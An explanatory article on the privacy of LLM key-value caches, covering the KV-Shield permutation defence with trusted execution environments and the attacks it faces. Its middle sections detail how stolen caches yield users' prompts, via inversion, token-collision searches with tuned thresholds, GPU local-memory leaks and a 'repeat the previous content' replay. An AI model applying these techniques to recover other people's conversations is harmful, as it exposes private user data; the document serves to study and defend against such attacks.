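# Protecting LLM key-value caches with permuted weights and trusted execution environments

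## What is a key-value cache, and who might read it?

A key-value cache (KV cache) is the set of intermediate vectors that a large language model keeps in memory while it generates text, so that it does not have to recompute them for every new word. The cache grows with the conversation, and someone who copies it and has the same model can often work out what the user typed. Encrypting the connection between user and server does not prevent this, because the model computes on unencrypted numbers, including those in the cache.

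Several research groups have tried to make stolen caches useless. In *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed KV-Shield, a scheme for phones that shuffles the model's attention weights once, when the model loads. The entries of every cached vector are then in a secret order, which the phone stores in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Later schemes replace the simple shuffle with heavier mixing, and attackers have broken one of them. How much protection any of these schemes gives depends on what the cache contains and who can read it.

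### Queries, keys and values

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which modifies it. The vector at any point in the stack is the token's hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, a hidden state has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers.

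Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The model multiplies the token's hidden state $x$ by three learned weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q = xW_q, \qquad k = xW_k, \qquad v = xW_v$$

The query works like a search term, the keys like labels to match against it, and the values like the content behind each label. If the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of all tokens so far, the result for the current token is

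$$\mathrm{Attention}(q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $qK^\top$ gives one score per token, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, stops the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is an average of the value vectors using these weights, with most of the weight on the tokens whose keys best match the query.

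A layer does this many times in parallel. LLaMA-2-7B splits its queries, keys and values into 32 heads of 128 entries each. Every head computes its own attention weights, and another matrix, $W_o$, combines the results. Most current models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position (rotary position embedding, or RoPE), which the formulas above leave out.

The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to everything before it. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values. Later steps reuse those keys and values but never the old queries. The serving software therefore stores the keys and values of every layer in a cache and discards the queries. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the last step would process 1,499 tokens through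 all 32 layers without a cache, but only one token with it.

The cache is revealing because it holds a separate entry for each token, in order. In the first layer of most current models, the value vector depends only on the token. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the public weights can therefore compute a dictionary from tokens to vectors in advance.

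### How large the cache gets

For each token, LLaMA-2-7B stores a key and a value in each of 32 heads, with 128 entries per vector, in each of 32 layers. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each, that makes

$$2 \times 32 \times 128 \times 32 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ bytes} = 1 \text{ MiB per token.}$$

Yang and colleagues take about 1,000 tokens as a typical conversation, which comes to nearly a gibibyte. Storing 16-bit numbers halves the figure.

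Many newer models save far more than that with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B has 28 query heads but only 4 key heads and 4 value heads, so seven query heads share each key-value pair. With 28 layers, its cache takes 2 × 4 × 128 × 28 × 4 bytes, or 112 KiB, per token. If every query head had its own key and value, it would take 784 KiB. ChatGLM3-6B has only two key-value heads and needs 56 KiB per token. Even so, Qwen2-7B's cache for a thousand tokens takes about 109 MiB, more than the secure memory of the phone chips that Yang and colleagues list.

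On servers, caches can outgrow GPU memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache of a single session with long documents or many turns at tens of gigabytes. Coding agents, which repeatedly extend the same context, produce even more cache data. *Gandalf* (2026), a study of flash storage for caches, uses two one-day traces of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to estimate that representative models would produce 81 to 240 terabytes of cache per day, with 8.6 terabytes in active use at the peak. No GPU holds that much, and recomputing it would waste scarce GPU time, so operators move caches elsewhere. LMCache (2026), whose software manages caches for serving engines, lists three tiers: GPU memory, the host computer's main memory, and shared storage such as an Amazon S3 bucket. With each move farther from the GPU, more people and programs might get access to the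 data.

### Permutation matrices and trusted execution environments

A permutation matrix consists of zeros and ones, with a single one in each row and each column. Multiplying a vector by it reorders the entries and does nothing else:

$$(5,\;7,\;9)\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix} = (9,\;5,\;7)$$

Multiplying by the transpose of $P$ undoes the permutation, because $PP^\top = I$, the identity matrix, so whoever holds $P$ can restore the original without rounding error. A vector of 128 entries has 128! possible orders, about 4 × 10²¹⁵, which is far too many to try. But the permutation doesn't change the values of the entries, so a reader without $P$ can still sort them or add them up. If the vectors of several tokens form the rows of a matrix, multiplying by a permutation matrix on the right reorders the entries within each vector, as in KV-Shield. Multiplying on the left reorders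 the tokens, as in KV-Cloak, a later scheme that draws a new permutation for each block of the cache.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor must decrypt the data before computing on it. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect data during computation by using hardware to keep the operating system and other programs away from the code and data inside. Phones usually use Arm TrustZone, which separates a small secure world from the normal operating system and its apps, known in this literature as the rich execution environment (REE). The secure world has little memory and no GPU, so a whole language model does not fit there. In clouds, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield an entire virtual machine from the company that hosts it and let the customer check which software the machine is running, a procedure called attestation. Nvidia's H100 and H200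 extend the protection to a GPU, called a confidential GPU, and encrypt traffic between the GPU and the processor. Everything outside the TEE counts as the untrusted side. Researchers mostly assume that the TEE itself is secure. Yang and colleagues do not consider side-channel attacks on it, and neither does *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026), which proposes a scheme for clouds.

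### Another process on the same device

The papers on cache protection consider three kinds of attacker. KV-Shield defends against the weakest, a malicious program on the user's own phone. Yang and colleagues assume this program can submit its own work to the GPU and read what the victim's computations left in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, but cannot read the GPU's main memory. The program inserts small monitoring jobs right after the model's attention jobs and collects whatever pieces of the cache it finds.

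The precedent they cite is LeftoverLocals, a flaw that Tyler Sorensen found while working with the security company Trail of Bits. A GPU consists of many compute units, each with 16 to 64 KB of local memory. A GPU program, or kernel, copies data there if it will use them repeatedly. When the kernel ends, another runs on the same unit, and the vulnerable GPUs did not wipe local memory in between. A kernel from another user's process could therefore copy the leftover data. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports that the attacker needs no special privileges and can read the data with fewer than ten lines of code.

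Trail of Bits reported the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center in September 2023 and made it public on 16 January 2024. Its report, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), lists four vendors with vulnerable GPUs: Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. The team observed the leak on devices from the first three, and Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were not affected. Intel did not respond, but the team found no leak in tests on its hardware. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units of 64 KB each, one pass of the attack captured about 5.5 MB. This added up to about 181 MB per query for a seven-billion-parameter model running in llama.cpp.

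In their demonstration, the attackers first collected about 80 MB of weights from across the model's layers, enough to identify which public model the victim was running and download the rest. Then they waited for the final output layer, which turns a hidden state into the next token. Its weight matrix, at about 128 MB, was too large to steal, but they had already downloaded it. The layer's input is a single vector of about 4 KB, which fits entirely in local memory, and they found it by looking for 4 KB of floating-point values with zeros on both sides. Multiplying this vector by the public weights gave them the token that the victim's model had just produced. This let them follow the model's replies, with some duplicates, gaps and near misses. To make the attack easier, they replaced llama.cpp's matrix-vector routine with their own, which cached the vector in the way they needed.

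The LeftoverLocals demonstration read the input to the output layer rather than the KV cache, and recovered the model's response. Yang and colleagues describe it as an interception of the KV cache, as do Belikov and Fedotov, but the Trail of Bits account does not support that description. An attacker could still plausibly steal keys and values this way, because an efficient attention kernel also loads pieces of $K$ and $V$ into local memory. Yang and colleagues report repeating the attack on a Xiaomi 12 phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, but they give no figures for it.

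KV-Shield puts the attention result back into its normal order before the layer continues, so every hidden state after that point is the ordinary one, including the vector that enters the output layer. If the output layer runs on the phone's GPU, permuting the keys and values would not have stopped the attack that Trail of Bits showed. The 80 MB of stolen weights are also a concern, because an attacker who sees the shuffled weights and can download the originals can compare the two.

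It is less clear how exposed phones are in practice. The attacker's program must run on the same machine while the victim's model is working. In Trail of Bits' tests, a background app could not use the GPU while another app was in the foreground, but the attack worked when the two apps ran side by side or the user switched quickly between them. The company believed that large cloud providers rarely let customers share a GPU in the way the attack requires, though it had no conclusive evidence.

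Vendors patched the leak unevenly. Apple confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable when the team retested it in January 2024. Qualcomm fixed some devices through a firmware update, and Imagination released a fix in December 2023. AMD took longest. Its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. AMD began rolling it out in May 2024, and the bulletin still listed October 2025 as the target for some consumer cards. The mode reduces performance and is off by default, so the new driver closes the leak only after an administrator switches the mode on.

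### The cloud operator and the accelerator

A cloud operator may be able to read the cache without any such flaw. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), who designed KV-Cloak, consider services that run the model inside a TEE but keep the bulky cache outside it, in ordinary memory or a storage pool, to maintain speed. The operator of that memory therefore has the cache. They assume that the operator also has the model's weights, either because the company owns the model or because the model is public, but cannot see the computation while it runs.

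Yi and colleagues, who broke KV-Cloak in November 2026, assume the same reader of stored caches, but also let the operator send its own prompts through the service and see the resulting protected cache entries. The attack works only if these prompts and the victim's pass through the same instance of the defence, with the same secret matrices. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services meet that condition. Their replacement, VeilKV, encrypts the stored cache to protect it from the same kind of reader. They explicitly do not consider hardware that can watch every intermediate result.

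Belikov and Fedotov consider a data centre with a few confidential GPUs, such as the H200, and many ordinary ones, such as Nvidia's L40S. The confidential GPUs alone would be too slow to serve all customers, so the operator would like the ordinary cards to do the large matrix multiplications. The adversary can read all of an ordinary card's memory and all traffic to and from it, in real time, and knows the public weights. It follows the protocol and only watches. Hiding the cache after it is computed would be too late, because the card multiplies the hidden states by $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and the adversary can read them there. A scheme against this adversary therefore has to disguise the hidden states before they reach the card. GELO does this by mixing them inside the TEE with a new secret matrix for every batch. In *SCX*, yuanmu97 describes another scheme for cloud serving as encoding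 the model's internal states so that intermediate computations reveal little, which also suggests an adversary who watches the computation.

Some of the disagreement about KV-Shield comes from assuming different adversaries. Belikov and Fedotov reject the scheme because the adversary sees the shuffled weights when they load onto the GPU, which is plainly true of the adversary they assume. Yang and colleagues assume a malicious app that cannot access the GPU's main memory. Whether the objection holds for that app depends on how much of the weights it can piece together from what passes through local memory.

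### Timing attacks are a different leak

An attacker can also learn about a cache without reading it. When two requests begin with the same text, serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them, often across customers. A request whose beginning is already cached gets its first token sooner. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support assistant whose hidden prompt contains a customer's name and account number. Another user submits guesses at the name and times the replies. A fast reply suggests that the guess was right.

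Scrambling the stored vectors does not prevent timing attacks. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the engine looks up a block by a hash of its tokens and of the blocks before it, so scrambling leaves hits and misses unchanged as long as customers share the cache. Luo and colleagues consider timing attacks impractical because vLLM stores tokens in blocks of 16 and the attacker has to guess a full block at once. Their argument is good when all 16 tokens are unknown, but weaker when the attacker knows the template and lacks only a name. The usual remedies are separate caches for separate customers, or delays that make a hit look like a miss. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses delays, but excludes attackers who can read the cache contents directly.

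## How does a stolen cache give back the user's words?

An attacker who has a copy of the cache and the model's weights can compute the prompt without guessing it from response times. Luo and colleagues tested three ways to do this on unprotected caches. The attacker can solve equations for a layer's input (inversion), try tokens until one reproduces the stolen vectors (collision), or load the cache into the model and ask it to repeat the conversation (injection).

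The experiments used seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, six from the LLaMA family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The prompts were 1,000 random samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The attacker had the cache of a single layer (the first, middle or last) for inversion and collision, and the caches of all layers for injection.

Two scores compare each reconstruction with the original. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the original is "please cancel my flight to Rome" and the attacker gets "please cancel the flight to Rome", five of the six words match, so the score is 0.83. BERTScore uses another language model to turn both texts into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are, so a good paraphrase also scores well. Identical texts score 1 on both scales, and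 failed reconstructions in this study mostly stayed below 0.1. Neither score penalizes a wrong digit in a card number more than a wrong article such as "the", so an attacker who wants exact details needs a score very close to 1.

### Solving for the input

A cached value is the layer's input times a known matrix, $v = xW_v$. If that matrix has an inverse, the attacker can compute

$$x = vW_v^{-1}$$

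For keys, the attacker first has to undo the rotation $R_i$ that RoPE applies at position $i$. This is easy, because the rotation is public and the order of the cache entries gives the position:

$$x = kR_i^{-1}W_k^{-1}$$

In the first layer, $x$ comes straight from the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it in a fixed table. The attacker compares $x$ with the table to identify the token.

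The inverse exists only if the matrix is square and loses no information. In LLaMA-7B, $W_v$ turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 numbers, so the attacker has as many equations as unknowns. LLaMA-3.1-8B uses grouped-query attention with eight value heads of 128 entries, which leaves 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns and infinitely many solutions. The method also works only on the first layer's cache. In later layers, $x$ also contains information from earlier tokens, and no table lists all the vectors that can occur.

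The results mostly follow this pattern. In LLaMA-7B, inversion scored 1.000 on both measures in the first layer and below 0.1 in the middle and last layers. On LLaMA-3.1-8B it failed even in the first layer, with a BERTScore of 0.071. LLaMA-3.2-1B was the exception. It also uses grouped-query attention, but an approximate least-squares solution recovered the text from its first-layer cache almost perfectly.

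It is unclear why the 1B model was so easy to invert. Luo and colleagues attribute it to the high rank of the model's projection relative to the size of its hidden state, but Meta's published dimensions do not support that. The 1B model projects 2,048 numbers to 512, a ratio of one quarter, which is the same as in the 8B model. The 3B model has a higher ratio, one third, yet inversion scored only 0.055 on it.

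Neither limit protects users much. In the first layer the attacker does not have to solve for $x$ at all, but can use the dictionary of value vectors that Yi and colleagues describe. Its entry for a token $t$ is the token's embedding $E[t]$, normalised and multiplied by the public projection:

$$v(t) = N(E[t])\,W_v$$

Some models also add a fixed bias vector. The 1,024 numbers in a LLaMA-3.1-8B value are too few to solve for 4,096 unknowns, but should be plenty to distinguish roughly 128,000 tokens.

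Deeper layers also reveal more than the inversion results suggest. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) fits a linear map from a layer's cached vectors to the embeddings of their tokens, then picks the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. One of the models tested is Kimi-VL, which uses multi-head latent attention, a design that compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter vector per token. The method identified every token from Kimi-VL's first layer, including tokens that were absent when the map was fitted, and 97.5% and 93.4% of tokens from the next two layers. Across all models, it identified at least 20% of tokens in every layer and 50 to 80% in most. It decodes each vector without using the neighbouring words, so a better decoder would probably recover more.

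Attackers can also search for an input that produces the same hidden states as the user's prompt at a deep layer. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) adjust trial embeddings until the model's hidden states match the stolen ones, then replace each embedding with the closest token. They recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a token-matching score (F1) of 86.88 out of 100. Their attack requires stolen hidden states, which a KV cache does not contain. In models like LLaMA-7B, however, an attacker can invert a deep layer's cached values to get the normalised hidden state, which may be enough for a similar search.

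### Trying out tokens

Collision avoids inverse matrices by running the model forwards. The attacker recovers the prompt from left to right. Once the first $i-1$ tokens are known, the attacker tries candidates for the next one, computes the key that each would produce in this context, and looks for the smallest distance to the stolen key:

$$t_i = \arg\min_{t}\,\bigl\lVert K_{\text{stolen}}^{(i)} - K^{(i)}(t \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\bigr\rVert$$

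The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The attacker identifies each token before trying the next, so the maximum number of trials grows linearly with the length of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most 2.56 million trials, whereas guessing all 20 tokens at once would take up to $128{,}000^{20}$.

The method works only if different tokens rarely lead to the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none with matching states. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart,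 a thousand times their threshold for a match, and distances were larger in later layers.

The proof covers hidden states, but a cached key is a projection of a hidden state, often to fewer dimensions. The proof therefore makes collision attacks plausible at every layer but does not quite guarantee that they work. Nikolaou and colleagues also built a matching algorithm for hidden states, which exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order.

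Luo and colleagues save time in a different way, by letting an attacker recognise the right token as an outlier without trying the whole vocabulary. In the right context, the right token reproduces the stolen vector apart from small rounding differences, so its distance from that vector is close to zero. Wrong tokens change most of the entries, and their distances roughly follow a bell curve far above the right token's distance.

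The attack tests candidate tokens in batches of 256 and stops when one's distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. About 0.13% of wrong tokens also fall that low by chance, so a batch of 256 wrong tokens has roughly a 29% chance of producing a false match. The attacker's copy of the model predicts how likely each token is to come next, and the attack tests the likely ones first. After "The capital of France is", the token for Paris will be in the first batch. This order saves work and makes a false match less likely, because the attack tests fewer wrong tokens before it reaches the right one.

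The attacker can also drop unlikely tokens. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, searching only the top eighth of candidates cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the reconstruction quality. Changing the threshold worked less well. At two standard deviations, the attack took 1.17 seconds, but the first-layer BERTScore fell from 0.877 to 0.531 because the attack accepted too many wrong tokens. At four standard deviations, it took 21.58 seconds and often missed the right token.

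Most of the remaining errors occur when the attacker accepts a wrong token before testing the right one. If 63 wrong tokens come first, the chance of rejecting all of them is about 92%. At that rate, the attacker would recover a 20-token prompt without a mistake only 18% of the time. In deeper layers, a wrong token also corrupts the context used to match every later token.

An enhanced version, which Luo and colleagues call Collision+, replaces the fixed rule with a measured threshold. The attacker feeds known texts to the model, records the distances of right and wrong tokens, and picks the threshold $\tau$ that maximises

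$$P(\text{success}\mid r) = P(d_{\text{other}}>\tau)^{\,r-1}\times P(d_{\text{target}}<\tau)$$

Here $r$ is the expected position of the right token in the queue, $d_{\text{target}}$ is that token's distance, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance of a wrong token. The first factor is the chance that all earlier candidates fail the test, and the second is the chance that the right token passes. An attack in which the adversary submits its own inputs and studies the results is called a chosen-plaintext attack. If the model is unprotected and its weights are public, the attacker can do all of this on a private copy.

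The table gives the BERTScores that Luo and colleagues report for the first, middle and last layers. Collision+ assumes that the right token is eighth in the queue.

| Model under attack | Inversion, first layer | Collision, first / middle / last | Collision+, first / middle / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.000 | 0.449 / 0.769 / 0.611 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.877 / 0.791 / 0.894 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
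| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.055 | 0.782 / 0.668 / 0.820 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.071 | 0.873 / 0.652 / 0.764 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.229 | 0.918 / 0.552 / 0.783 | 1.000 / 0.983 / 0.996 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled, attacker has only the base model | 0.083 | 0.642 / 0.492 / 0.635 | 0.894 / 0.258 / 0.762 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, attacker has only LLaMA-7B | 0.067 | 0.058 / 0.070 / 0.069 | 0.075 / 0.062 / 0.060 |

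Luo and colleagues call the basic collision attack universal, but that is too strong for scores between 0.449 and 0.918, because text recovered at that level would often contain a wrong name or number. The word fits the enhanced attack if the attacker has the exact weights. That attack recovered nearly everything from any one of the three layers, with or without grouped-query attention. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, it did equally well on two other prompt sets, one of general instructions and one of school mathematics problems.

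The last two rows cover an attacker who has the wrong weights. DeepSeek made LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled by training LLaMA-3.1-8B further. An attacker who has only the base model never gets an exact match, but the right token often still stands out. The enhanced attack reached 0.894 in the first layer and 0.762 in the last. In the middle layer it fell to 0.258, worse than the basic version, apparently because the right token there was far behind the eighth place assumed in setting the threshold. One layer is enough, so an attacker with the whole cache would use the first. Setting the threshold is harder with the wrong weights, though, because the attacker has to see caches that the fine-tuned model produced from known text.

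An attacker with the weights of LLaMA-7B recovered nothing from a LLaMA-2-7B cache. The two models have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector sizes, although Luo and colleagues describe this as a test across architectures. Meta trained the models separately, so their weights are unrelated. Knowing a model's design therefore does not help an attacker who lacks the weights of that model or a closely related one.

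### Asking the model to repeat the conversation

An injection attack recovers the user's words without a search. The stolen cache contains keys and values but no queries, so the attacker has to supply them. The attacker loads the cache into a copy of the model, as if the conversation were still going on, and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." The instruction's tokens produce queries that match the stolen keys, and the model generates a version of the earlier text.

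That wording worked best of the four that Luo and colleagues tried. It averaged 0.58 on BERTScore and 0.42 on ROUGE-L over six models, leaving out the failed attempt on LLaMA-2-7B. An attacker would usually learn what the conversation was about but could not trust the details. The attack worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model (BERTScore 0.610) as on its base (0.616), so an attacker could still use the base model to recover text from a cache that the fine-tuned model had produced.

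The highest score, 0.765, came from LLaMA-7B. Luo and colleagues suggest that its separate keys and values for every head preserve more of the context than the shared ones in newer models. This is a guess, since LLaMA-7B is the only model in the comparison with separate keys and values. They also say the attack exploits instruction-following training, but LLaMA-7B had no such training. The attack may require only that language models readily continue a text by copying earlier parts of it.

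Injection takes a single run of the model, but it fails without the cache of every layer. It could have an advantage over collision where a server deletes less important tokens from the cache to save memory, because collision needs an unbroken sequence, while a model might still summarise the tokens that remain. Luo and colleagues argue this but give no measurements.

### The replay attack on a phone

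Yang and colleagues described much the same attack a year earlier, when they proposed KV-Shield. Their malicious program collects pieces of the cache and observes what kinds of jobs the GPU is running to work out which public model the victim uses. It then feeds the cache and a prompt chosen by the attacker into that model's attention module, and the model reproduces the conversation.

The only evidence that the attack works on a phone is one sentence in the KV-Shield paper about repeating LeftoverLocals on a Xiaomi 12. The paper omits the model, the number of conversations tried, how much of each cache was captured, and how closely the output matched the original. It also does not test the attack on permuted caches, so its claim that KV-Shield stops the attack is purely theoretical. It is also unclear what was replicated, since the original LeftoverLocals demonstration did not use the KV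 cache.

The memory leak is believable, since Sorensen and Khlaaf observed it on phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, chips from before and after the one in the Xiaomi 12. Collecting a complete cache through it would be much harder. The Adreno 740, a recent Qualcomm phone GPU, has eight compute units. If each holds 64 KB, the upper end of the usual range, one pass of the attack could read at most 512 KB. Qwen2-7B's cache for a thousand tokens is more than 200 times that size, and the attacker would have to capture all of it and put the pieces in order.

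Injection is an odd choice for this attacker because it needs the most data. A collision attack would need only one layer, about 4 MB for the same conversation. Yang and colleagues do not discuss collision or inversion, and a defence against replay alone may not stop either attack.

### What a defence has to hide

To stop inversion and dictionary lookups, a defence must hide the exact values in the cache. Changing them slightly does not stop collision, which only requires the right token to stand out from the others. Luo and colleagues added random noise to the cache of LLaMA-3.2-1B, and at one setting the model's score on a reading test fell from 0.457 to zero. The enhanced collision attack could still identify an estimated 95% of tokens, because even a distorted vector was closer to the right candidate than to the wrong ones. A defence must therefore also remove statistical fingerprints,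 including any that survive shuffling, such as the sorted list of a vector's entries.

The cache must also be unusable in an ordinary copy of the model, or an attacker can load it into one and prompt the model to repeat the text. Secretly permuting the keys should prevent this. If the stolen keys are in one order and the attacker's queries in another, their dot products no longer measure how well they match, and the model attends to the wrong tokens. KV-Shield permutes the queries along with the keys in the user's own model, so attention still works there.

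## How does permuting the weights hide the cache?

KV-Shield reorders the columns of the query, key and value weights in a secret order before the model runs. The GPU then computes and caches every key and value in that order. The attention result is also permuted, and the TEE, which holds the permutation, restores the original order before the layer continues.

### The threat model and the design principles

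Yang and colleagues want to protect the user's conversation, not the model's weights. Their attacker is the malicious app described earlier, which can read the GPU's local memory but not its main memory or the TEE.

The scheme follows three design principles: deploy the model without modification, keep the original keys and values invisible to the GPU, and use the GPU as much as possible. The scheme does rewrite three weight matrices in every layer, so "without modification" presumably means that a developer can ship an ordinary model without retraining it, and the phone does the permuting. Hiding the original keys and values from the GPU altogether is more than the threat model requires, because the attacker can read only local memory.

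The TEE has too little memory and no GPU for running attention itself, but the untrusted GPU can compute on permuted vectors directly.

### From loading the model to the next layer

The protocol has a setup phase and a part that repeats for every token:

1. When the model loads, the TEE draws a random permutation matrix $R$ and keeps it.
2. In each layer, the TEE replaces the weight matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ with $W_qR$, $W_kR$ and $W_vR$, and the GPU receives only the permuted versions.
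3. For each token, the GPU multiplies the layer's input $x$ by the permuted weights. Since $xW_kR = kR$, it gets the key that the ordinary model would have produced, but in the secret order. The same holds for the query and the value.
4. The GPU adds the permuted key and value to the cache and computes attention with the permuted query.
5. The GPU sends the attention output to the TEE, which multiplies it by $R^\top$ to put the entries back in their normal order.

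Luo and colleagues say that KV-Shield permutes the rows of the weights, whereas these equations permute the columns. Both descriptions can be right because libraries such as PyTorch store the transpose of $W$, so a column in the equation is a row in memory.

The TEE can store $R$ as a list of positions, which holds the same information as the full matrix. For LLaMA-2-7B, the list has 4,096 positions and takes up 8 KiB, while the matrix would have about 16.8 million entries, almost all of them zero. In *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (STIP), Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023) used such a list in an earlier scheme with permuted weights and found that reordering by index is faster than multiplying by a matrix.

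Yang and colleagues permute the weights of every layer but don't make clear whether each layer gets its own $R$. If all layers share one, an attacker who works out the order in a single layer can unscramble the whole cache. Separate permutations would take up another 8 KiB per layer.

### Why attention gives the same result

Take a single attention head with cached keys $K$ and values $V$. With the permuted vectors, the GPU computes these scores:

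$$(qR)(KR)^\top = qRR^\top K^\top = qK^\top$$

The first step uses the rule that transposing a product reverses the order of its factors, and the second uses $RR^\top = I$. The scores are therefore the same as in the ordinary model. They are also in the same order, because $R$ rearranges the entries within each vector and does not reorder the tokens.

Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and applying softmax gives the same attention weights as before. Call this row of weights $w$. The ordinary output is $a = wV$, and the GPU gets

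$$w(VR) = (wV)R = aR$$

The TEE then computes $(aR)R^\top = a$, which completes the proof.

The proof uses only the fact that $RR^\top = I$, so it also works for matrices that blend the entries instead of just reordering them. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) proves this more general version and calls such matrices rotations. The paper's goal was to merge separately trained models, not to hide data. Merging works better after rotating one model's weights to bring them closer to the other's.

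Their version also covers models that add a bias vector $b$ to the query, key or value. Since $(xW + b)R = xWR + bR$, the bias needs the same permutation as the weights. The equations for KV-Shield don't include biases, so anyone implementing it for such a model would have to permute the biases too.

Queries and keys must share one matrix, or the two factors would not cancel when queries are multiplied by keys. Values can use a different matrix, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' scheme. KV-Shield uses the same $R$ for all three, so an attacker who recovers the order of the values also knows the order of the keys. A separate permutation for the values would prevent this with almost no overhead.

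The proof assumes one head and no RoPE. Multiple heads and RoPE both restrict which permutations work.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose that vectors have four entries and that the secret order is 3, 1, 4, 2. The new vector then starts with the old third entry, followed by the first, the fourth and the second:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The model is processing the second token, which attends to the first token and to itself.

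| Vector | Normal order | Secret order |
|---|---|---|
| Query of the second token | (1, 4, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2, 4) |
| Key of the first token | (2, −1, 3, 0) | (3, 2, 0, −1) |
| Key of the second token | (2, 0, 1, −1) | (1, 2, −1, 0) |
| Value of the first token | (4, 0, 2, 6) | (2, 4, 6, 0) |
| Value of the second token | (0, 8, 2, 2) | (2, 0, 2, 8) |

In the normal order, the dot product of the query with the first key is

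$$1\times2 + 4\times(-1) + 0\times3 + 2\times0 = -2$$

In the secret order, it is

$$0\times3 + 1\times2 + 2\times0 + 4\times(-1) = -2$$

The sum contains the same four products in a different order. The dot product with the second key is 0 either way. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of −1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights:

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.27, \qquad \frac{e^{0}}{e^{-1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.73$$

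The GPU averages the permuted values with these weights and gets (2.00, 1.08, 3.08, 5.85). The TEE moves the first entry to position 3, the second to position 1, the third to position 4 and the fourth to position 2. The result, (1.08, 5.85, 2.00, 3.08), is what the ordinary model would have computed.

Suppose an attacker copies the permuted cache and loads it into an ordinary copy of the model. Even if that copy produces the same query, the query is in the normal order, (1, 4, 0, 2). Its dot product with the first stolen key is 3 + 8 + 0 − 2 = 9, and with the second it is 1 + 8 + 0 + 0 = 9. The model therefore gives both tokens a weight of one half instead of 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is (2, 2, 4, 4). In a real model, such errors would build up over many tokens and layers, so if the attacker asked the model to repeat the conversation, it should produce nonsense.

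Yuan and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they permuted the weights instead of the cache. They gave a permuted 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 a prompt whose vectors were not permuted to match. After "I'm a language model," it produced unrelated word fragments.

### Advantages of permuting the weights

With permuted weights, the keys and values are already scrambled when they leave the matrix multiplication, and multiplying by $WR$ takes no longer than multiplying by $W$. If the GPU instead permuted each vector after computing it, the original would exist on the GPU for a moment, and the extra work would grow with the conversation. For a 1,000-token prompt, LLaMA-2-7B would have to permute 64,000 key and value vectors, each with 4,096 entries across all heads of a layer.

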